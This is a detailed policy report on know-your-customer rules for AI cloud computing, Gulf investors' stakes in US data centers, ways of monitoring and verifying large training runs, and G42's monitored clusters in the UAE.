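1. The seller identifies the customer. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, and checks them against government registries.
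2. It traces the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it.
3. It compares the customer's purchases with a size threshold. Only customers buying enough computing power to train one of the most capable models go through the full checks.
4. It keeps records of what it sold and what it refused to sell, and watches for use that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose.
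5. It reports high-risk customers to the government and refuses those the law bars.

The threshold keeps the scheme small. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computing used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers rarely spend that much without talking to a salesperson, and the seller already counts chip-hours for billing, so it would not need to look at anyone's code. But without seeing the code, the seller can't easily tell whether a customer has described its purpose honestly.

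Signs of high risk would include funding from an unclear source and directors with strong ties to a country of concern. A customer that could not explain where its capital came from might lose access. Egan and Heim preferred such checks to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a seller can cut off rented computing power at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip.

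Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. The US government planned to check only foreign customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to the American companies that use the most computing power, so that officials could also spot domestic risks. Even a broad scheme would have gaps, because customers may spread their work over several providers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers' records do not cover companies that use their own chips.

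### The proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied part of this scheme to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", who rent out computing resources on which customers run their own software. It would have required each provider to have a written program for identifying customers and to check whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the provider would have had no further duties under the rule. Otherwise, it would have had to verify their identities and keep their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses for two years after the account closed. It would also have had to decide in advance when to refuse or close the account of a customer it could not verify.

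The proposal had no size threshold for these identity checks, so they would have applied to small foreign customers too. Separately, providers would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days about any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. OpenAI is American, so providers would not have had to report its own training runs at Abilene under this rule.

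The definitions do not fit state-owned customers well, because they require a beneficial owner to be an individual. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund owns 60 percent of a customer and four unrelated people own 10 percent each. None of the four reaches the 25 percent ownership threshold, and the state is not an individual, so the provider would have to decide whether somebody else, perhaps the fund's chairman, exercised "substantial control". The department asked for public comments on what that phrase should mean.

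A company organized under American law also counted as American, whoever owned it, so an Emirati company could have rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary. The provider would still have had to look for foreign beneficial owners. It would also have had to report a large training run if the subsidiary was acting on its parent's behalf, which the provider would first have had to recognize.

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF agreed that foreign actors should not exploit American clouds but argued that flaws in the planned rules would make them ineffective. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF for another objection, that customer checks conflict with privacy law. The department said it had tried to keep its proposal consistent with privacy obligations.

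In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted the Commerce Department to delay requiring reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Their concern is reasonable because foreign customers can often rent computing power elsewhere.

The proposal's identity checks came from an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, and its training reports came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as not finalized in a summary based on a March 2025 copy.

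There has been no sign of a final rule since then. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide from late October, opens with a summary of federal requirements for data center developers. It includes investment screening, a Justice Department data program and export controls, but no rule on identifying cloud customers.

### The rules and bills that followed

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on warning signs for companies that deal in advanced chips or rent them out. Such guidance has some legal force because export law can treat a seller who deliberately ignores a warning sign as having known about the violation. BIS's general list of warning signs includes orders that don't match the buyer's needs or business, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). But the guidance does not require a cloud company to identify every customer.

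The January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China requires customer checks. According to the text on GovInfo, the American exporter must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about the risk of making these certifications, which cover what happens in someone else's data center.

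Congress has considered restricting remote access since at least July 2023, when a House bill proposed to ban support for remote use of controlled chips by people in China or Macau. That bill expired when that Congress ended. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access. BIS's own rule in November partly overlapped with the bill. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. That would help against smuggling but would not show who was renting the chips.

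The measures other than bills stand as follows:

| Measure | Who has to check or report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | American sellers of computing power | No known final rule |
| Guidance on warning signs, May 2025 | Chip exporters and cloud companies | Advice, still in use |
| Chip sales to China, January 2026 | The exporter, relying on information from the buyer | In force |
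| Remote access, November 2026 | Companies supplying or running chips abroad | In force |

### The duty falls on the seller

The 2024 proposal included an example that resembles the arrangement at many AI data centers. An American company, A, agrees to train a model for a foreign company, B, using computers in a building that belongs to company C. If the model is large enough, A has to report the training run. The example gives C no duty and does not mention its shareholders.

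It makes sense to put the duty to check customers on the company that rents out the computing power, since it knows its customer and a landlord or investor may not. At the Shackelford campus in Texas, Oracle would have the duty because it owns the chips and rents them out. MGX's reported seat on the board of Vantage, the landlord, would not oblige MGX to check anyone or entitle it to see Oracle's customer records. The same would be true at Aligned Data Centers, where MGX is reportedly the largest shareholder, as long as Aligned only leases out space.

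Landlords can still choose to check their tenants. WilmerHale advises developers to set up know-your-customer checks for tenants and cloud customers, using BIS's warning signs. A landlord that follows this advice learns about the company signing the lease, but usually not about that company's customers.

One line of the proposal may have covered cloud providers' own shareholders. It would have required providers to certify each year the number and locations of "the IaaS provider's foreign beneficial owners". This could be a drafting error, since the proposal elsewhere uses "beneficial owners" to mean the people who own or control a customer. Taken literally, the line would have required a provider to tell the Commerce Department how many foreign individuals owned or controlled it and where they were, but not their names.

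### Core42 in Minneapolis

Core42, G42's cloud company, rents data center space in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported in May that Core42 had become the main tenant of a converted office building at 1001 Third Avenue South in Minneapolis, taking 20 megawatts of capacity.

Middle East AI News' *Core42 US footprint expands, adding 20MW in Minneapolis* reports that the developer Legacy Investing spent more than $70 million raising the building's capacity from about 2 megawatts to 21. In January 2026 Cloud Capital, a data center investment manager, and Arcapita, an asset manager based in Bahrain, bought the building for $235 million through a joint venture. They plan to add 10 megawatts.

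Both the landlord and the tenant therefore have Gulf money behind them, although Arcapita has no known connection to G42. Arcapita's purchase announcement (2026) described the tenant as "a leader in sovereign AI and cloud inferencing solutions". Press reports in May identified the tenant as Core42. No federal know-your-customer rule required anyone to disclose the tenant's name.

Twenty megawatts is about 2.4 percent of the computing load at Abilene. If Core42 filled that capacity with equally efficient chips, it could perform roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over 90 days, at 40 percent of the rated speed, this comes to:

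5 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is above the reporting threshold for large training runs in Biden's 2023 order. Arcapita's description suggests that Core42 will mainly use the site for inference (running finished models for customers), so a training run that large may never take place there. Core42 also has a much larger lease in New York State, for more than 70 megawatts at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus over ten years, with an option on another 135.

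#### The foreign company as the one doing the checking

If the 2024 proposal had become law, the building's owners would not have had to identify Core42, because they rent out space and electricity rather than computing power. Core42 would have had to identify its own customers, because the proposal covered any American person or company selling computing power, and an American subsidiary of Core42 would qualify. One might expect a foreign company like G42 to be scrutinized under such rules, but its subsidiary would have been responsible for carrying them out. If the Abu Dhabi company had sold the computing power directly, without an American subsidiary, it might have had no duty at all, depending on whether it counted as located in the United States.

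Core42 would have faced closer supervision if it had rented chips instead of installing its own. If it had rented them from Microsoft through its Abu Dhabi company and resold the computing power, Microsoft would have had to make sure that Core42 ran a proper customer identification program. Microsoft would also have had to end the arrangement within 30 days if Core42 failed to correct known problems. Where Core42 owns the chips, it deals with its customers directly, and no American cloud company has to check how it identifies them.

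A foreign-owned company can still check its customers honestly. Foreign banks in the United States, including some owned by foreign governments, have to follow American rules against money laundering, and bank examiners inspect them. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department assess computing providers and request audits, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Without a final rule, Core42's operation in Minneapolis has no general duty to check its customers, and nobody inspects whether it does.

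The customer checks in the 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE apply to the Abu Dhabi campus, so they don't cover the Minneapolis site either. Middle East AI News presents the Minneapolis lease as part of the UAE's promise to match investment in the Gulf with investment in the United States. It is unclear whether renting an American building counts as investing in, building or financing a data center. If it does, the UAE would get credit toward its promise for a site where Emirati managers choose the customers.

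### When the customer is related to the owner

In a hypothetical case where a shared owner would matter, MGX owns 34 percent of an American data center landlord and appoints two of its six directors. The landlord leases 100 megawatts to a company that installs its own chips and sells computing power to G42 in Abu Dhabi. In reality, Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both MGX and G42.

The effect on customer checks, assuming the 2024 proposal were law, depends on who the tenant is:

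| Tenant selling the computing power | Who would check G42 | Effect of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| An independent American cloud company | The cloud company | Little, since MGX only part-owns the building |
| An American cloud company in which MGX is also the largest shareholder | The cloud company | Its managers might hesitate to refuse or report G42 |
| Core42's American subsidiary | The subsidiary | It would be checking its own parent company |

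If the cloud company were independent, G42's orders might still benefit MGX indirectly by helping to fill the data center, but MGX's directors would have no role in the know-your-customer check.

If MGX also owned a large part of the cloud company, the cloud company's managers would have to examine G42, a customer whose chairman chaired their largest shareholder. The proposal would not have required them to compare G42's owners with their own company's. They might not have collected the chairman's name unless they decided that he had substantial control over G42. Egan and Heim's version would probably have revealed the connection, because it requires the names of the customer's directors.

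When Core42 sells computing power to its parent, G42, it knows who the customer is but may not know how G42 uses that power or whether it passes some on to others. An unrelated seller would have a reason to ask, if only to protect itself from penalties, but a subsidiary might accept a vague answer because it depends on its parent for money and senior appointments.

If G42 used its own subsidiary's machines, there might be no customer under the proposal, which defined one as a person or company that contracts with the provider for an account. G42 and its subsidiary might never sign such a contract. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by labeling its use as internal. The same argument applies to American companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta. But G42 is foreign, and the proposal was meant to bring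 training runs by foreign companies to the government's attention.

### Customer records in the owner's hands

Customer checks also create valuable records. A seller that followed Egan and Heim's list would know who was about to train a large model, who owned the company and roughly what it planned to do. The seller would also record which customers it had refused or reported. A foreign state could use this information to follow a rival's plans, or to warn a friendly company that American officials were interested in it.

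The 2024 proposal would have required providers to protect the identity records with encryption or similar methods, withhold them from third parties without a lawful reason to see them, and limit access to employees who needed them. A shareholder would normally be a third party. The status of a director appointed by the shareholder is less clear, because directors usually have wide rights to see company records and the proposal did not mention directors.

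Directors could also become involved through an exemption in the proposal. A provider would have been exempt from the identity checks if it had an approved program for preventing abuse of its services. The board, one of its committees or a senior manager would have had to approve the program and help oversee it. If a company gave this job to its full board, a director from a Gulf fund would help decide which kinds of behavior counted as suspicious. The exemption did not cover reports on large training runs.

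For now this problem is mostly theoretical, because no Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at a large American seller of computing power. Core42 is again the exception, because G42 owns the company that holds the records.

### What American law covers, and what it could add

The best reply to these worries is that American law still governs the sale. When Oracle rents chips at Shackelford to a customer, its staff approve the sale and keep the records. Prosecutors can demand those records even if a Gulf fund owns part of the building. A director who told employees to falsify a required check could expose the company, and perhaps himself, to penalties.

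This reply works well for landlords and for small shareholders in cloud companies. It is weaker for Core42, because G42 has only a little over 30 employees in the United States, according to LinkedIn data cited by Middle East AI News, so contractors or managers abroad may do much of the work. American courts can compel a company to hand over its records, but if no rule requires the company to identify its customers, the courts can get only the records it chose to keep. The same is true of a cloud company with no foreign owners.

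The simplest change that could help with the conflicts that ownership creates is to disclose the ownership. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that chip exporters record a buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners and shareholding percentages, then sign a standard form for BIS confirming that they have verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. If sellers of computing power filed the same details about themselves and their largest customers, officials could see when the same person chaired companies on both sides of a sale. Listing parent companies would also identify state owners, which a list of individual owners could miss.

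Sellers would have to collect much of this ownership information themselves. Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to help expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

An independent compliance officer could decide on sales to affiliates. The January 2026 chip rule includes a model for this. Before each export to China, a laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. BIS can withdraw its approval of a laboratory at any time. An outside officer at Core42 could work under similar terms, with authority to refuse G42's orders and a duty to report G42's large training runs. The officer would still depend on Core42's engineers for accurate usage records, so occasional audits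 would be necessary.

An information barrier would keep customer files within a small compliance team. Directors appointed by an investor could see total sales and the number of refusals, but not customers' names. This costs little, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether people were respecting the barrier. It also wouldn't stop a parent company from replacing the whole team.

CFIUS could ask for such terms when a Gulf fund buys into a cloud company, if it has jurisdiction over the deal. It usually can't review a new lease like Core42's. The Commerce Department could cover both by finishing the 2024 proposal and adding rules for affiliates. Trump's 2021 order still gives the department a basis for checking foreign customers of cloud companies, but Egan and Heim thought it would probably need further authority from the president to cover companies that use their own chips.

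## Monitoring of training runs since 2023, and what a co-owner can see or block

Customer checks show who rents a cluster but not what they do with it. To detect the training of a very large model, an outside authority needs to know roughly how much computing the job takes. Most laws passed since 2023 measure this in total operations, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilization (the share of that speed achieved) and how long the job runs.

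Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the model on which Washington based G42's first approval in 2025. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the run comes to:

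100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 78 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and almost eight times the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. The cluster would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the state one in about 12 days.

Each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster would draw 200 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the load at Abilene. Over 90 days it would use 432 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 40,000 American homes use in a year. A run that just reached 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need about 13,000 chips and 26 megawatts.

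The result also depends on numerical precision. These chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers now use 8-bit numbers for much of their training. The legal thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Core42's 20-megawatt site in Minneapolis could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the 8-bit speed, but about 8 × 10²⁵ at the 16-bit speed. Whether a run there passed 10²⁶ operations could therefore depend on which precision the developer set in its code.

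### What a landlord can work out from the power

The landlord of the 100,000-chip site would know that its tenant drew 200 megawatts for 90 days. If it also knew the type of chip, perhaps from the cooling specifications, it could estimate how many there were. It would still have to guess their utilization and numerical precision. At 25 to 50 percent utilization and 8-bit or 16-bit precision, the total could be between 4.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. That range also assumes a single large training run, but the tenant may have been serving a finished model to users instead.

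A data center's power use gives some clues about whether its chips are training a model. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions swings of tens of megawatts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) uses production data to show how these swings occur in each training step. When chips are answering users' requests instead, power use tends to change more gradually over the day. A landlord with fast enough meters could probably distinguish training from serving users, a task that researchers call workload classification.

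Detecting training runs from swings in power use may get harder. The swings can damage grid equipment, so engineers smooth them with batteries, dummy calculations and energy storage in the racks' power supplies. A meter on the grid side of a large battery may then show almost constant power use. A developer could use the same equipment to hide a run.

| What an overseer needs | Landlord | Cluster operator | AI company |
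|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Estimate from power use | Exact | Exact |
| Peak speed | Only if it knows the chip, and not the precision | Knows the chip and can often infer the precision | Exact |
| Utilization | A guess | Estimate from chip activity | Exact |
| Time | Dates of heavy power use | Exact | Exact |
| Purpose and training data | Unknown | Mostly unknown | Known |

A director of a data center landlord would normally know less than the landlord's engineers, because board papers contain monthly totals rather than second-by-second readings. Through its reported seat on Vantage's board, MGX could learn when a data hall filled up, but probably not what ran there.

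### Who has to report

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. About 40,000 GB300 chips, drawing some 80 megawatts, would reach that level at 16-bit precision.

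The duty to report clusters would have applied to Oracle at Abilene, as the owner of the chips, but probably not to the landlord. A special purpose vehicle that owned chips would presumably have had to report too, even if a Gulf fund held part of it. The order did not require reports to name the cluster's shareholders. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting both kinds of report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

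The laws that followed put the duty on the developer:

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | What the authority learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Developers and holders of large clusters | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | Large runs, safety tests, cluster locations | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10²⁵ operations | Which models pass the threshold and, on request, the computing and energy used | In force |
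| California's SB 53 | Developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations | Summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | 10²⁶ operations | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European law comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company that plans a 90-day run on 100,000 chips knows before it starts that it will pass the threshold. The duty depends on whether the model is offered in Europe, so it could apply to a run in Texas but might not apply to one on MGX's planned French campus if the developer never released the model in Europe.

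California's law requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so officials may learn about a powerful model before its release. The law does not require developers to notify the state when a training run begins.

No federal law requires developers to report large training runs. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would impose greater duties on larger developers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, says licensed outside organizations would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework was adequate. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none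 had reached the House floor.

Congress had stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before each release.

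The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit the growth of models' abilities or the "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is an obvious input, so CAISI could in effect cap the size of a training run, and would then need a way to measure it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and data centers.

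Another bill would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A partly Gulf-owned landlord might have to file such a report. But annual energy figures are weak evidence about training, because a site that drew 200 megawatts for 90 days and then stood idle would report about the same total as one that drew 49 megawatts all year.

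### Evaluators inside the AI companies

An outside evaluator can also get the numbers directly from the AI company. Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan for this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

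Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

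An evaluator with access to the training schedule could learn every number in the calculation, and what the run is for, without asking Oracle or Vantage. MGX's reported director at Vantage could not block this and would not see the results before the public does. Evaluators mainly judge whether models are safe, so how closely they track the size of each run will depend on their agreements.

This arrangement also leaves a lot to the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic received the November plan coldly. But the White House is moving partly in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its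 AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Evaluators inside Anthropic would not notice a training run at a company that had never let evaluators in, and they could miss one that their hosts concealed. The landlord's rough power records could therefore be a useful check. If a site drew 200 megawatts for 90 days and the developer reported a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that run would account for only about a quarter of the computing the site could have done in that time, and an evaluator could ask about the rest.

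### Checking a run without trusting the developer

Governments that distrust one another would want more evidence than a company's own statements. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues discussed several ways to make large training runs visible, including an international register of AI chips and monitoring that would reveal the type of work without exposing its contents. Later research has examined the engineering in more detail.

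*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Multiple layers help because any one can fail. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a hidden run and the layers failed fully independently, all six would miss it about 1.6 percent of the time.

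This design study did not include a working system. It concluded that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

Researchers have tried to prove what a chip computed by repeating some of the work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model during training. The developer would later hand over its training history, and an inspector would rerun only short stretches to see whether they led from one saved record to the next. The inspector would need somewhere secure to handle the developer's most valuable secrets.

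A similar method works for models already in use. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) regenerated models' answers and compared them with the originals. Rounding causes small differences even when the operator used the stated model, so the method has to distinguish these from cheating. In tests, it detected a compressed version of a model almost perfectly within about 300 tokens, or pieces of words. Such a test might help an inspector check a claim that a cluster is only serving users, because the operator would have to explain the use of any chips that the verified answers don't account for.

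Location checks are closer to everyday use. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates location from how long replies take. It could help confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi are still in the region. The check is less useful at a data center in Texas, where the chips' location isn't in doubt, because it doesn't show what work they do.

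Most of these methods need access to the chips or the network between them. At Shackelford, that would mean asking Oracle. Only power sensors would clearly involve the landlord's equipment.

### G42's monitored clusters

The only known arrangement of this kind with a Gulf company is in the UAE itself, and it grew out of years of American pressure on G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* account of Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. Gannon reportedly became a way for Emirati officials to learn what the US government wanted changed.

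Microsoft was the first outside party known to have inspection rights. TNW reports that its 2024 agreement with G42 gave it the right to audit how G42 used its technology. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* cites Microsoft officials as saying that company staff watched G42 remove and discard Huawei equipment. A G42 representative valued the scrapped Chinese hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value.

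#### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its security system for American chips the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). When the company received its first approval for Nvidia chips in November 2025, it announced that the RTE had also won approval under Commerce Department guidelines (AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). BIS was still discussing its requirements with G42 at the time (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

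G42 lists access controls for buildings and computers, screening of staff, continuous logging, and separation of the regulated systems from others. It says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures. A log kept under these rules should record who entered a system and when, but not necessarily what model they trained.

#### The common operating picture

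In February 2026 G42 announced another layer, the "common operating picture," which is supposed to show continuously where the American chips are, who controls them, and whether their use is authorized. The company also plans to track how much computing each regulated cluster performs, using cryptography to make the records hard to falsify. It mentions "token-level tracking" without defining it. Tokens could be the pieces of text a model processes or the digital passes that admit users to a system, and tracking one would give officials very different information from tracking the other.

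If the system worked as announced, officials could see the number of chips, the user, the hours of use and perhaps the utilization. They could then estimate the size of a training run better than any public system now allows. But the system is meant to catch unauthorized access, especially from China. A very large run by G42 itself would be authorized, and the announcement includes no commitment to alert officials to it.

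Accounts differ on who will see the records. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). Helberg called the system a voluntary pilot. G42 promises only "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities," which could mean a live display in Washington or a report when BIS asks for one.

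G42 also sells privacy from foreign governments. According to the CSIS paper, its executives said that Core42's software encrypts customers' data so that a foreign government with a legal claim to the data can obtain it but not read it. This encryption doesn't rule out records of who used which chips and for how long, but it would make it much harder for an American official to find out what a customer was training.

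#### No independent test so far

G42 wrote its February announcement as a statement of intent. Nobody has published an audit of the RTE or evidence that the common operating picture is running. The promotional site UAE Preferred describes outside validation of the RTE but gives no results. Microsoft can audit, but it is also a shareholder and supplier.

The nearest thing to an outside inspection was a tour of a G42 and Microsoft data center by American policy scholars in late 2024, before the November approval. Company representatives told them that the center's security matched normal US commercial standards. The scholars found nothing to contradict this, but asked whether such standards would be enough against state-backed attackers. CSIS describes a site visit and private interviews, but the visitors did not test the controls.

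The legal basis of the system has also become less clear. G42 presents the RTE as a way to meet its license obligations, but the company has not needed licenses for these chips since July, and the July rule in the Federal Register does not mention the RTE.

#### Nothing comparable at Western sites

No public document extends the system to Gulf-funded data centers in the United States or Europe. When G42 received its chip approval, chief executive Peng Xiao promised to "match in the US" what it builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer," according to Inc. Arabia. MyJoyOnline's *U.S. Opens Advanced Chip Gateway to G42* lists G42 operations in California, Minnesota, Texas, New York and France. Xiao's remark reads more like a promise of equal investment than of equal monitoring at those sites.

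G42's February announcement is worded broadly enough to cover American chips anywhere in its infrastructure, but Helberg spoke only of clusters in the UAE. MGX, a separate company, has announced nothing similar for Aligned, Vantage or the French campus. American officials may therefore end up with better records of a G42 cluster in Abu Dhabi than of one in Minneapolis.

### What a co-owner could block or learn

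If a US agency asked to put power sensors in a partly Gulf-owned data center, without a law to back the request, the landlord would have to agree to work on its electrical rooms, and the tenant might have to agree to the data leaving the site. A fund with a veto over the landlord's budget could refuse to pay for the sensors, or keep asking for legal advice until the request lapsed, while a fund with one of seven board seats could object but would lose the vote.

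If a co-owner blocked monitoring, the tenant could often still do it by fitting its own sensors inside its racks. Congress could also override the block by making the monitoring compulsory, since a shareholders' agreement can't excuse a landlord from obeying the law. A co-owner's power to block is therefore greatest while monitoring is voluntary, as most of it is now.

Confidentiality clauses are probably a bigger obstacle. Leases commonly bar a landlord from disclosing what it learns about a tenant, except where the law requires it. Under such a clause, an engineer at Aligned who recognized the power pattern of a huge training run could not freely report it to the federal government, whoever owned the company. A lease could permit reports to a named agency, but a fund with a say in large leases could oppose that term by arguing that it would deter tenants.

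Monitoring can also give information to the wrong people, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues recommend methods that protect privacy. A second-by-second power record could reveal when a developer started training its next model, whether the run crashed, and how long it lasted. If the sensors sent this record to the landlord's control room, the landlord's managers could see it, and perhaps a curious director could too. Encrypting the readings so that only the agency could read them would avoid most of this problem. Reports from evaluators inside OpenAI don't pass through the landlord.

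A co-owner can lobby without access to the site. A cap on the size of training runs would hurt landlords that expect to fill ever larger campuses, so Aligned might oppose a cap even if all its shareholders were American. Gulf ownership would add a government with its own interests and direct access to the White House. If Aligned hired a lobbying firm, the Lobbying Disclosure Act would require the firm to name any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of Aligned, presumably including MGX, but the filings would not show a private conversation between Sheikh Tahnoun and the president.

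### Equity as a reason to cooperate

Gulf ownership could also make an international agreement to limit large training runs easier to reach. Such an agreement would need the cooperation of countries that host the runs, and the UAE plans 5 gigawatts of data center capacity at home. The UAE also has billions of dollars in sites in the United States and France, which the American and French governments could freeze if it broke the agreement. Its largest AI company has already agreed, at least on paper, to let a foreign government see who uses its clusters, though no American cloud company has publicly offered Abu Dhabi the same.

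Emirati leaders may also take the subject more seriously than most. A foreign official told two of the CSIS authors that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to do any human job in the near future and sees this as an economic and security revolution. A government that believes this has a motive to avoid a catastrophe, but an equally good motive to get as much computing power as it can before others do.

An equity stake may give a co-owner little control over a facility or its output, as a case from nuclear energy suggests. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent share of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, with a right to part of its output. The share did not give Iran control of the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the money and the fuel, and Iran never received the enriched uranium. They settled in 1991, and Iran kept its shares.

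France could refuse because the plant and its operators were on French soil. The United States can likewise order monitoring at Aligned's American sites without asking Abu Dhabi. It has no such authority over the campus in the UAE, where it would need Emirati consent. In return, American officials could offer the UAE something such as a share of what monitors learn about large training runs elsewhere. Sharing that information would give Abu Dhabi a reason to keep the system working, but Abu Dhabi also owns part of three rival developers and would gain an official source of information about all three.

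## Emergency shutdown: who can switch off a jointly owned data center

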